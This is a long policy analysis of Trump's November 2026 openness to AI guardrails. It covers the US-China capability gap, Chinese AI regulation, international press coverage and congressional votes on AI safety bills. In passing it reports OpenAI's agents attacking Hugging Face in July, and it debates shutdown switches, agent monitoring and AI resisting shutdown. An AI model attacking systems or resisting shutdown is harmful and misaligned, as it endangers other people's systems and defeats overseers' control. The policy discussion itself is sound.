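"Winning" the AI race makes most sense if a country can gain a permanent lead, for example by being the first to build a sufficiently capable system. Otherwise, a country that is a few months ahead has to keep working to stay there. The record so far looks more like the second case. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to the research group Epoch AI, but three years of leading have not made that lead permanent.

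Trump's side can answer that the next three years may be different, because AI now helps to build AI. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, suggests that the American lead may be growing for this reason. If leads compound, a lead of a few months could become permanent. But Amodei gave the same development as a reason to slow down. Whether AI that improves itself is a reason to hurry or to wait depends on whether one mainly fears China or the AI systems themselves.

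Trump also argued in September that winning would itself help deal with the risks, Superville and Tang reported. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This argument is reasonable for cyberattacks from abroad, since a defender with the better model has a good chance of finding the weak points first. But the lead doesn't help when the danger is an American system, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

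### How far behind China is

Most measurements put Chinese AI models well under a year behind American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself reported a lag of three to six months, though it has an interest in making the lag look small.

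Other evidence from 2026 suggests a smaller gap. Stanford University's annual AI Index found the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a percentage is hard to convert into months, and models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world behind two American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) noted that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish.

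All of these comparisons use publicly available models. Laboratories in both countries may have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

"About a year" is therefore probably too long, and four to eight months is a better estimate. This correction helps Trump's argument, because a shorter lead leaves less time for safety work. A critic who cites Kimi K3 as evidence that the United States has failed to build a large lead is also showing that the country has little room for delay.

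### Whether China has no guardrails

Trump's claim that China has no such restrictions, which Reuters reported in paraphrase, is false as a general statement. China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, keep their output in line with "core socialist values", and stop and report illegal content. If a service could sway public opinion, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

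In practice, a company in China needs official clearance before it launches a chatbot. A technical standard from February 2024 indicates what this involves. The company tests its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Trump's June order on AI security ruled out mandatory preclearance, so Chinese companies face stricter rules on this point.

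Labelling rules followed on 1 September 2025. Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn users about content that appears synthetic. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge the labels.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI, such as companion chatbots. Providers would have to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over the conversation if a user talked explicitly about suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean at Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told the Global Times in November 2026 that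 China now had special rules for human-like AI and for agents. She did not give dates or say what the rules require, and the word she used, *guifan*, can refer to non-binding standards as well as binding law.

The Chinese rules have a large gap in the area that most worries American safety advocates. The 2023 measures exempt research and any service that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. Neither the 2023 measures nor the labelling rules make a developer publish a plan for catastrophic risks, as SB 53 does, or hire an outside auditor, as the FRONTIER Act would.

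The best defence of Trump's claim is that he may have meant only that China doesn't limit how powerful a model its companies can build, which seems right as far as these rules go. Much of what China does regulate is speech, and few Americans would call political censorship a guardrail. But SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't limit how powerful a model can be either. Neither country has many limits on capability, but China has placed more duties on AI companies in general, and for longer.

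### What guardrails cost

China's progress casts doubt on the claim that guardrails slow a country down. Chinese companies have needed clearance for public chatbots since 2023, and they caught up rapidly over a similar period. The German broadcaster DW says China went from as much as five years behind the United States to a few months behind.

China has gained ground while regulating its chatbots, but it might have caught up even faster without the rules. Its progress may also partly reflect its position as a follower, since following is easier than leading when the follower can see what works. DW also mentions accusations that Chinese firms stole intellectual property.

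California's SB 53 provides a more direct test. It took effect in January 2026, and in April the government's testers still found an eight-month American lead, slightly above Epoch's long-run average. The comparison showed no sign of a slowdown, though a few months under one light law is limited evidence.

Estimates of how much money AI rules cost companies are easier to find than estimates of how much time they take. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that complying with the EU's planned AI Act would add up to 17 percent to a company's investment in a high-risk system if the company had no safeguards already. That would hurt a small firm, but the proportions are different for the developers that the FRONTIER Act covers. If an annual audit cost $5 million, three years of audits would add 1.5 percent to the AI spending of a company at the bill's threshold of $1 billion over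 three years, and a negligible share for the biggest developers.

Trump could fairly say that delay matters more than money. How much it matters depends on the kind of delay a rule causes. A mandatory 30-day review before each release would make every American model a month late. That would cut a seven-month lead to six months, where it would stay, because companies could work on their next models during the review. A rule that slowed research itself would do more damage, because the loss would grow. If American progress ran 10 percent slower and China's didn't change, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year, and a seven-month lead would disappear in almost six years. If American progress ran at half speed, the lead would disappear in 14 months.

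These figures are rough. They overstate the loss if Chinese companies learn from American models, because slower American progress would then slow Chinese progress too. But if AI is speeding up AI research, the lost months would have been unusually productive, and the figures understate the loss.

The AI executives who backed a slowdown in September wanted a coordinated one, which suggests they agreed with Trump about the drawbacks of slowing down alone. His best reply to them is that coordination requires Beijing's consent.

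### What the September summit did and did not do

Trump could have asked for that consent when Xi Jinping visited Washington on 24 and 25 September, but he chose not to. Before the talks he said that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg.

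Besides the channel for AI incidents, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. It isn't clear whether a case like the Hugging Face attack would qualify, or which government would decide.

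The United States and China did not even agree on a name for the talks. The White House's announcement was about "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The summit put no limit on what either country could build. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), published on a small AI news site, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as reporting "no specific new AI developments". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the leaders left unresolved. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the AI dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

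An incident channel is still worth having. If an AI system attacked a power grid, a quick message could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, called the idea "better than nothing", but said countries also need ways to prevent an incident, according to Raw Story's *'Square that circle'* (2026).

Trump's reluctance is hard to reconcile with his condition. A limit that bound both countries equally would not put the United States behind, so someone whose only objection to guardrails was falling behind China should prefer an agreement with China to almost any domestic law. In public, Xi has been more willing than Trump. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that when the leaders met again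 in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged coordination between them on keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation.

The administration can reasonably reply that the country that is behind gains from any agreement that holds back the leader, so Xi risks little by making his appeals. Cheating would also be easy to hide, because a data center training a forbidden model looks much like one doing ordinary work. These are reasons to demand strong verification and perhaps to turn down a weak treaty, but they don't explain why Trump ruled out guardrails before the talks began.

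Bessent said after Shenzhen that the two leaders had agreed on one limit, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would go beyond the 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. According to EconoTimes, the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, so the agreement may be looser than Bessent suggested. He insisted that it had nothing to do with competition, and he was right, since neither side falls behind if both keep to it.

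### Selling chips to the rival

Trump wanted the United States to win, but some Republicans and people around him were pushing to sell China more of the advanced chips it needs to build powerful AI. Roose also said he didn't understand how anyone could want both.

The charge had some basis in policy. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. Chinese companies are short of computing power, so good chips are among the most useful things an American company could sell them.

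Defenders of the sales argue that the H200 is a second-tier chip, that the revenue pays for American research, and that Chinese companies which depend on Nvidia have less reason to buy from domestic chipmakers. Bessent's remarks in November weaken the last argument. He said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If so, the offer had done little harm but had not made China dependent on Nvidia. The further behind Chinese chipmakers are, the more an H200 would help a Chinese laboratory that bought one.

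The contradiction remained at the time of the CBS interview, but the administration has since reduced it. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including for overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the two countries' improved relations.

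Chip policy also affects guardrails. A longer American lead over China leaves more room for safety rules at home, and export controls, if they work, lengthen that lead without putting any safety duty on American developers. Selling better chips to China shortens it. A president who allowed such sales and then rejected safety rules because China was too close would have helped China catch up.

### Which guardrails would pass

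A strict version of Trump's condition would reject any rule that could by itself let China overtake the United States. A cautious assumption is that the US lead is only four months, the smallest Epoch has measured since 2023.

Duties to publish and report would easily meet this condition. SB 53's safety frameworks and incident reports take up staff time, but a company can keep training and releasing models while it writes them. Whistleblower protections would also meet it easily. The FRONTIER Act's annual audits probably would too, because the auditors can work alongside the developers. The Act's power to suspend a dangerous model is a closer case, but it covers only imminent catastrophic risks.

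Most rules on how people use AI would meet this condition because they hardly affect frontier research. Neither Minnesota's ban on AI-generated nude images nor Colorado's requirement to explain automated decisions makes it harder to train a better model. China already requires labels on synthetic content, so a similar American rule would be acceptable even if the United States refused to adopt any rule that China lacked.

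A 30-day review before release would meet the condition because it would leave American companies with a three-month lead. A licensing system with no deadline would fail because officials could hold a model back indefinitely. A six-month pause that only American companies observed would also fail because it would leave them two months behind, but if their lead were really seven months, they would still be one month ahead. A pause of any length would meet the condition if China joined and both sides could verify it.

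The June curbs on Anthropic meet this condition because they ended after 18 days and did not apply to other American developers. Even so, Anthropic's customers lost more access to frontier models under the curbs than anyone has lost under SB 53. The same order would not meet the condition if it applied to every leading American company for half a year.

The test also gives little support to preemption. Even dozens of state laws like SB 53 would be unlikely to delay a company by four months. Trump's 2025 warning about China and state laws would be right only if states passed much stricter laws, such as limits on training or open-ended licensing.

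## How the press in the United States and abroad read the remarks

Reporters mostly agreed on what Trump had said about guardrails on 8 November, partly because many relied on the same short Reuters story. They differed over how far he had gone. Reuters reported "some openness", a Bulgarian news site described him as ready to work with Democrats, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that his attitude had loosened. Several other outlets led with his story about threatening an AI executive with jail.

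### The Reuters story

Reuters ran a four-paragraph story under the headline "Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails". Bdnews24, a Bangladeshi site that published the story, put the quotation and the condition about China directly under the headline, so even readers who skimmed would have seen that Trump's acceptance had a limit. Reuters interpreted the remarks only in the last paragraph, where it contrasted them with his earlier preference for letting companies police themselves and said the level of safeguards was unclear.

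The contrast Reuters drew is fair but incomplete. Trump had opposed broad rules since 2025, and the September accord relied on companies policing themselves. But Reuters left out his July remark that "you need some guard rails" and the June curbs on Anthropic. Someone who knew only about the preference for self-policing would wrongly take the November remarks as a first step towards government intervention.

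Reuters also didn't mention preemption or the December 2025 order. A reader in Dhaka would not have learned from the story that Trump, who didn't mind guardrails, had been trying to stop states from enforcing their own. The omission is understandable, since the story was only four paragraphs long and, as far as anyone reported, state laws did not come up in the interview. But other newsrooms based their own stories on it and repeated the omission.

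### American outlets

CBS gave the subject little prominence. The headline on CBS News' summary named the midterms and immigration, and the introduction covered the economy, the Iran war and possible departures from the administration. CBS News listed AI last of six topics in its description of the broadcast. The network also had bigger news to report, since Trump had hinted in the interview that some top officials might leave, and an hour later he announced that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff.

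CBS's editors had the whole interview and evidently didn't think the guardrails remark was among its main news. This suggests that it seemed less striking to them than a war and a lost election, but it is little evidence of whether Trump had changed his mind.

Fox News Radio supplied its stations with a short script to read around a clip of Trump speaking. WFMD in Frederick, Maryland, posted it that evening as *POTUS* (2026). In the script, the announcer says that Democrats are promising to regulate AI and data centers, and that Trump is "willing to work with them" as long as the United States can compete with China. After the clip, the announcer says that voters are rejecting data centers, that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a freeze, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called for a pause on advanced superintelligence models.

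These are among the strictest ideas in the debate. Nothing in Trump's reported words suggests he was willing to discuss them, but a listener could easily have thought he was. The script included a looser version of his condition about China but none of his earlier positions. It did not mention that he had called fears about AI a hoax in September, so it gave listeners no reason to hear the remark as a change.

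Newsweek's later coverage focused more on what Trump would do with Democratic bills. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) recalled his pre-election promise to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. She suggested that he might have to reconsider, particularly on AI, because it is one of the few areas where both parties support legislation. On this view, any change would come from pressure in Congress and wouldn't require Trump to have become more worried about AI.

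Giella quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. He said voters had rejected "Big Tech" and that 81 percent of them wanted candidates who support AI safety, according to his group's poll. Few people would tell a pollster they oppose safety, so the figure doesn't show support for any particular rule. Steinhauser was optimistic about the next Congress, but he put his hopes in the Democrats and bipartisan cooperation, and he didn't mention Trump in the passage Giella quoted.

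She also reported the administration's response to a series of technology outages that hit air travel, Microsoft and CNN. Officials said the outages were unconnected and they had found no cyberattack. Vice President Vance said he saw no crisis coming, but the government had to "be prepared for everything". Ten days after the broadcast, the White House did not sound in a hurry to regulate AI.

On 20 November Trump described how he expected to deal with the new Congress. Skinner (2026), in *Trump says Democrats could help him get more done*, wrote that Trump had "signaled a willingness to work with Democrats". Trump's own account was less friendly. He expected Democrats to send him bills, which he would veto. After a month or so he would start offering to trade, saying he'd veto "unless you want to do this and this and this".

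The offer extended beyond AI. In a phone call with CNBC on 5 November, the day before CBS taped its interview, Trump said he could "absolutely work with Democrats". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump says he can work Democrats' despite midterm election losses* reported that he named trade and financial issues as examples. He might well have made the same offer if Douthat had asked about another subject. It is still significant that he didn't exclude AI, because eight weeks earlier he had called people traitors for warning about AI.

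### The outlets that led with the jail story

The technology site Futurism led with the threat to the unnamed executive. Wilkins (2026), in *Trump Says He Secretly Threatened to Arrest the Head*, added that it remained to be seen whether Trump was telling the truth. IBTimes UK was similarly careful, noting directly under its headline that he had given no name, specific allegation or evidence. EconoTimes also mentioned jail in its headline.

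Foreign outlets picked up the story widely, but some dropped part of the doubt about Trump's account. A headline from the Russian news site Lenta.ru, *Трамп рассказал о несостоявшейся отправке в тюрьму главы крупной ИИ-компании* (2026), refers to a jailing that fell through, as though officials had nearly carried it out. NOWnews, a Taiwanese site, reported that an AI tycoon had almost been jailed. The French outlet Off Investigation was more cautious in the text of *Quand Trump souhaitait envoyer le patron d’un géant de l’IA en prison* (2026), where it wrote that Trump "a prétendu" (claimed) to have made the threat.

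The headline of *特朗普自曝警告某AI巨头CEO：准备坐牢*, a post by the blogger 穗城流年 (2026) on the Chinese portal Sina, calls the person Trump described a CEO, but Trump does not use that title in the blogger's long translation of the exchange. In that version, Trump first speaks only of someone who was doing bad things with AI. Douthat asks whether this was the leader of a big AI company, and Trump agrees that it was one of the giants. Trump may well have meant a chief executive, but in this translation Douthat is the one who describes the person as a company leader.

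In the same translation, Trump says the Justice Department had handled the case, a detail the shorter reports left out. The translation is one blogger's, so it is only modest evidence that federal prosecutors made the threatening call.

The stories about the jail anecdote were relevant to policy because the anecdote was Trump's own example of how the government could deal with AI risks, and it was much more concrete than "guardrails". A reader who saw only Reuters would have concluded that he was warming to safeguards of some kind. His record since June better fits the conclusion a reader would have drawn from the jail story alone, that he controls AI companies by having officials threaten them.

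### How Chinese newsrooms retold it

The technology desk of 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) published its version just over an hour after CBS posted the transcript. It repeats the Reuters report, except that it has Trump saying he doesn't mind *jianguan hulan*, or "regulatory guardrails". The English leaves open whether his guardrails could include binding law, but by adding "regulatory", the translator implied that they could.

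The Global Times article, also on 凤凰网, used "safety guardrails" instead, which is closer to the original. Its headline was neutral, roughly "Trump's latest statement on AI". The text said Trump was willing to "accept certain safeguards" and presented this as a quotation from Reuters' analysis, though Reuters had written of "some openness to safeguards". The reporter then stated outright that Trump's attitude had loosened, which Reuters had only implied by putting his old position next to the new remark.

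The newspaper also interviewed Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, making its report one of the few from abroad with any analysis of its own. She pointed out that Trump spoke after the midterms, when Americans were opposing data centers and asking for stricter AI regulation. She said it remained to be seen whether the federal government would take concrete steps. Her caution was sensible given the evidence available the day after the broadcast. Her mention of the federal government was the closest any of these reports came to addressing which level of government would act.

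Xiao also criticised American technology companies for treating AI as a winner-takes-all race and for saying that regulation slows innovation. She thought the competition could be healthy, and described China's system of AI rules as fairly complete.

That last remark reads like a response to Trump's claim, reported by Reuters, that China had no such restrictions. The Global Times and the other two Chinese reports left out the claim, so their readers missed part of his argument for his condition. The editors may have thought the claim too obviously wrong to repeat, may not have wanted to publish a criticism of China, or may simply have cut a subordinate clause.

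Cailian, a Chinese financial news agency, left China out of the exchange. In its story, 东方财富网's *AI安全之争持续发酵！特朗普再谈AI：风险可控 不介意设置护栏* (2026), the interviewer asks whether the United States should accept risks to keep its lead, and Trump says he doesn't want regulation to make the country fall behind, but neither names a rival. This makes Trump's condition sound like a general worry about losing ground, and a reader couldn't tell that an agreement with China might satisfy it.

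In other respects Cailian gave more background than any other outlet. It noted that Trump had spent months playing down AI risks, had called the warnings a hoax and had repeatedly opposed slowing down. It also cited a September statement in which he promised only to encourage AI, but to be careful, and said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies would control the risks if necessary. That statement came two months before the jail story and expressed much the same idea.

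Cailian then cited Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash. Burry had argued that Trump opposes an AI slowdown because he can't risk the economic collapse that would follow. In Burry's view, building AI infrastructure is the only thing holding up the American economy, and Trump's team knows it.

Burry was explaining Trump's refusal to slow AI down, and Cailian doesn't present him as commenting on the interview. But his theory suggests which guardrails Trump would tolerate. Incident reports and audits would cost little and wouldn't affect the construction boom, while limits on data centers or training would threaten it. The theory differs from Trump's own explanation, because a president worried about a recession would resist such limits even if China agreed to the same ones. Trump's reluctance to seek limits from Xi in September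 fits the theory reasonably well. Burry is a well-known sceptic of the AI boom who makes money when shares he has bet against fall, so his claim that AI is the economy's only support needs independent evidence.

### From "openness" to "willing"

The Bulgarian site Mediapool credited Reuters but emphasized cooperation with Democrats in its headline, *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* ("Trump is ready to work with Democrats on safeguards", 2026). Reuters had put the manageable risks first and mentioned the Democrats in its second paragraph. "Ready" is also stronger than "open", which doesn't imply being prepared to act.

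The table compares the Reuters story with a radio script and three Chinese reports. The English for the Chinese reports is a translation.

| Report | Trump's attitude | His condition | What is unclear | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Open to safeguards and to working with Democrats | Not "a deep second position" behind China | The level of safeguards | Companies police themselves |
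| WFMD (Fox News Radio) | Willing to work with Democrats | Able to compete with China | Not mentioned | None |
| 凤凰网 (technology desk) | Open to safeguards, willing to work with Democrats | Not a distant second to China | The level of measures | Companies regulate themselves |
| 凤凰网 (Global Times) | Willing to accept some safeguards | Not far behind China | How far the rules would go | Companies regulate themselves |
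| 东方财富网 (Cailian) | Open to AI regulation, willing to work with Democrats | Not falling behind | How open he is | Self-regulation, "hoax" remarks |

None of the five mentions preemption, the December 2025 order or any state law.

"Willing" fairly describes Trump's attitude to talking with Democrats, since he had told CNBC much the same thing days before and repeated it at his press conference on 20 November. It describes his attitude to the safeguards less well. "I don't mind guardrails" expresses a lack of objection, so "open" is about as strong a word as it supports. The Global Times applied the willingness to the safeguards instead of the talks, which would lead a reader to think he had agreed to something.

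Cailian made a similar jump when it wrote that he was open to AI regulation. Regulation was the thing he attached his condition to.

Some Chinese retellings also narrowed the uncertainty. Reuters' phrase "at what level" could mean how strict the rules would be or which level of government would set them. 凤凰网's technology desk kept both meanings by using a word for a rung in a hierarchy. The Global Times wrote about how far the rules would go, and Cailian about how open Trump was. Both dropped the question of who would set the rules, on which Trump's record is clearest.

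### Whether the remark was new

Reporters had already described Trump as open to guardrails more than once that year. In July, Subramanian reported for Bloomberg that Trump wanted guardrails, a stronger verb than any in the November headlines. The story opened with his worry that burdensome rules would hamper American companies competing with China. On 13 September, NPR published Duster's (2026) *Trump warns against slowing down AI*, whose full headline continues "but he is not against some guardrails". It closely resembles the coverage from eight weeks later.

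The next day, after Trump's Truth Social posts, CBS News, which would later interview him, ran a very different headline, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). His November remarks look like a shift from this position, which had also been the most recent one to get wide attention.

Yet some Republicans didn't take the posts as his final word. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, told Axios on 23 September that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune thought the threats from AI were real, so he had a reason to describe Trump as persuadable, and he may have said so publicly to help persuade him. But Trump signed the accord six days later, and in November he said roughly what Thune had led people to expect. Thune's account is good evidence that Trump's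 openness predated the defeat, especially since Thune had to work with him on legislation.

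## What the remarks changed for AI legislation in Congress

From January 2027 Democrats will be able to pass an AI bill through the House without any Republican votes, and through the Senate with four. Overriding a veto would take many more. Trump's remarks to CBS therefore matter mainly for whether he vetoes a bill, and they matter most for bills that some Republicans support but most do not.

### The votes each step needs

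Mary Peltola beat the Republican incumbent in Alaska, the last undecided Senate race, and gave Democrats a 56–44 majority, according to AFP's *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority* (2026). Democrats had won at least 258 of the 435 House seats by 22 November, according to the Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), which gave no final total. That leaves Republicans with at most 177. The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat votes against the party.

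| Step | House votes | Republicans needed | Senate votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 218 | None | 51 | None |
| End a filibuster | Does not apply | Does not apply | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 | Up to 32 | 67 | 11 |

Four Republican senators should not be hard to find. Josh Hawley of Missouri and John Kennedy of Louisiana have each sponsored an AI safety bill. John Thune, the Republican leader, has been working on another with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Ted Cruz is helping him. None of the four Republicans was up for election in 2026, so they should all still be in the Senate in January, but they support three different bills.

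Getting 11 Republican senators to help override a veto would be harder. They would be a quarter of the Republicans in the new Senate, and the 32 needed in the House would be almost a fifth of the Republicans there. Republicans defied Trump in such numbers once in his first term. In December 2020, weeks after losing an election, he vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Both chambers easily overrode the veto. But Congress regards the defense bill as something it has to pass, and Trump was about to leave office. In 2027 he will have two years left, and Congress does not regard any AI bill as something it has to pass.

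Republicans who worry about their own voters might still be tempted to support AI legislation. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is better evidence than the seat totals that the subject mattered on election day. But the poll combined AI and data centers, so it doesn't separate voters angry about a data center's effect on their electricity bills from voters afraid of rogue models. A Republican could respond to the first group without doing anything about AI safety.

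Trump's consent decides whether a bill becomes law when it attracts between four and ten Republican senators, or when it attracts more but falls short of two-thirds in the House. With fewer than four, the filibuster would stop the bill regardless of his position. Most of the bipartisan safety bills probably fall in the range where his consent is decisive, though none has had a vote that would test this.

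Trump could let an AI bill become law without signing it if he didn't object to it but didn't want his name on it. A bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is still in session.

### "Mr. Veto" and the offer to Democrats

Giella reported that before the election Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and refuse legislation led by Democrats. He cannot fully keep both that promise and the offer he made on CBS, because from January almost every bill that reaches him will have come through Democratic leaders. His remarks on 20 November about vetoing first and trading afterwards fall between the two.

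If he means that, a first veto of an AI bill would start a negotiation. It's unclear what he would ask for, and it might have nothing to do with AI. But since November 2025 he has pressed Congress for one national standard in place of state AI laws, and he didn't get it from a Republican Congress.

Thune gave the fullest account of Trump's private view. He told Kight in September that he and Trump had talked a few weeks earlier, as the issue was getting "pretty hot", and that some of Trump's resistance was a reaction to public "paranoia and noise". As Thune understood him, Trump wanted companies to work out how to secure their own systems rather than have Congress or the administration do it for them. That is a narrower openness than Thune's phrase "not really dug in" suggests. It is consistent with the voluntary accord Trump signed six days later, but it doesn't show that he would sign a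 bill.

Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that the industry should first decide how to regulate itself, and that Congress could then "codify" some of the result. It would be awkward for Trump to call a bill ruinous if it copied the promises in the September accord, since he signed them himself. Such a bill would also be weaker than most Democrats want.

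The remarks may have helped Republicans in Congress more than Democrats. In an interview on 14 September, Thune said of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Trump posted the same day that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president, so Thune was openly disagreeing with him. The next day Speaker Mike Johnson, who had wanted some guardrails over the weekend, said the companies could "self-police". Since 8 November a Republican who supports an AI bill has been able to quote the president instead of contradicting him. By early December, though, no Republican leader had publicly endorsed a particular bill because of Trump's interview.

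### The safety bills

Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Roll Call found that none of the safety bills had enough support to pass. Any bills still pending when the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The bill Trump could accept most easily is the Stop Rogue AI Act, from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards and guidelines for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and letting people grant or withdraw their access. Gottheimer called agents that nobody can see or verify a "five-alarm security risk", Giella reported. NIST's guidelines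 are normally voluntary, so the bill would create no new duty for developers, and a careless company could ignore the guidelines. For the same reason, the bill would probably leave state laws alone, and Trump could sign it without contradicting anything he has said about regulation.

The AI Kill Switch Act goes further and would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to suspend or shut them down. If a system was causing harm, the secretary of homeland security, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence could intervene. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the bill shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for intervening, which it lacked when the Commerce Department used an export law against Anthropic in June.

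Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks requiring a shutdown switch is misguided. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being switched off, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. The July attack partly supports him, since it went on for days and a switch is no use until somebody notices that it is needed. But that is a reason to require both monitoring and a switch. Waiting until a model can resist shutdown before requiring a switch would also leave little time to develop one.

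The Kill Switch Act may suit Trump best of the bills that would impose real duties. Keeping a shutdown mechanism does not slow training, so it would not leave the country behind China. Three of his own appointees would have the power to use it, which he might welcome because he thinks AI mainly needs a strong president. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would constrain him. Some Democrats may dislike the Kill Switch Act for giving his appointees control over shutdowns, since an administration could threaten to shut down the models of a company it wanted to punish.

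Neither Giella nor Roll Call mentions a clause in the bill that would preempt state laws. Without one, the bill would override a state law only if a court found that the two conflict, and there is little state law for it to conflict with. California's legislature passed a bill requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 has no such rule. If Democrats send Trump this bill in 2027, it will test his remark more directly than anything has since the interview, because they will be asking him to accept a guardrail without offering him anything on state laws.

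Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act was based on a similar idea. It would have required developers to install a way for people to shut a system down in an emergency, but the Senate blocked it in September. Kennedy is a Republican, so this was not a party-line rejection of a Democratic idea. The bill's failure suggests that even a simple requirement with an appealing name can fail in the Senate.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. A federal duty to report incidents would easily meet Trump's condition about China, and his task force already demands such reports. But the federal duty would overlap with the reporting rules in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so the sponsors would have to decide whether states could keep shorter deadlines.

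Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally. He welcomed that but wanted "a little more process around it". Hawley is a useful ally for Democrats because he is a Republican who wants to turn Trump's informal practice into law. How well the bill fits Trump's condition depends on whether a company could release a model before the tests were finished.

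Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a far stricter bill in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The bill would bind only American companies, so it does not meet Trump's condition.

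In November Casar named a narrower aim as a priority for the new Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The idea has spread beyond the party's left. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, usually a moderate, suggested that senators "consider banning" it in a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released on 19 November. He was concerned about systems that advance "autonomously" beyond human control, and a law would need a similar limit. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) described today's frontier models as already writing their own internal code, so a loosely worded ban would cover much of what AI companies do every day.

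Trump would probably object to the narrower ban too, since it would also bind only American companies and could cost them their lead.

### The bargain over state laws

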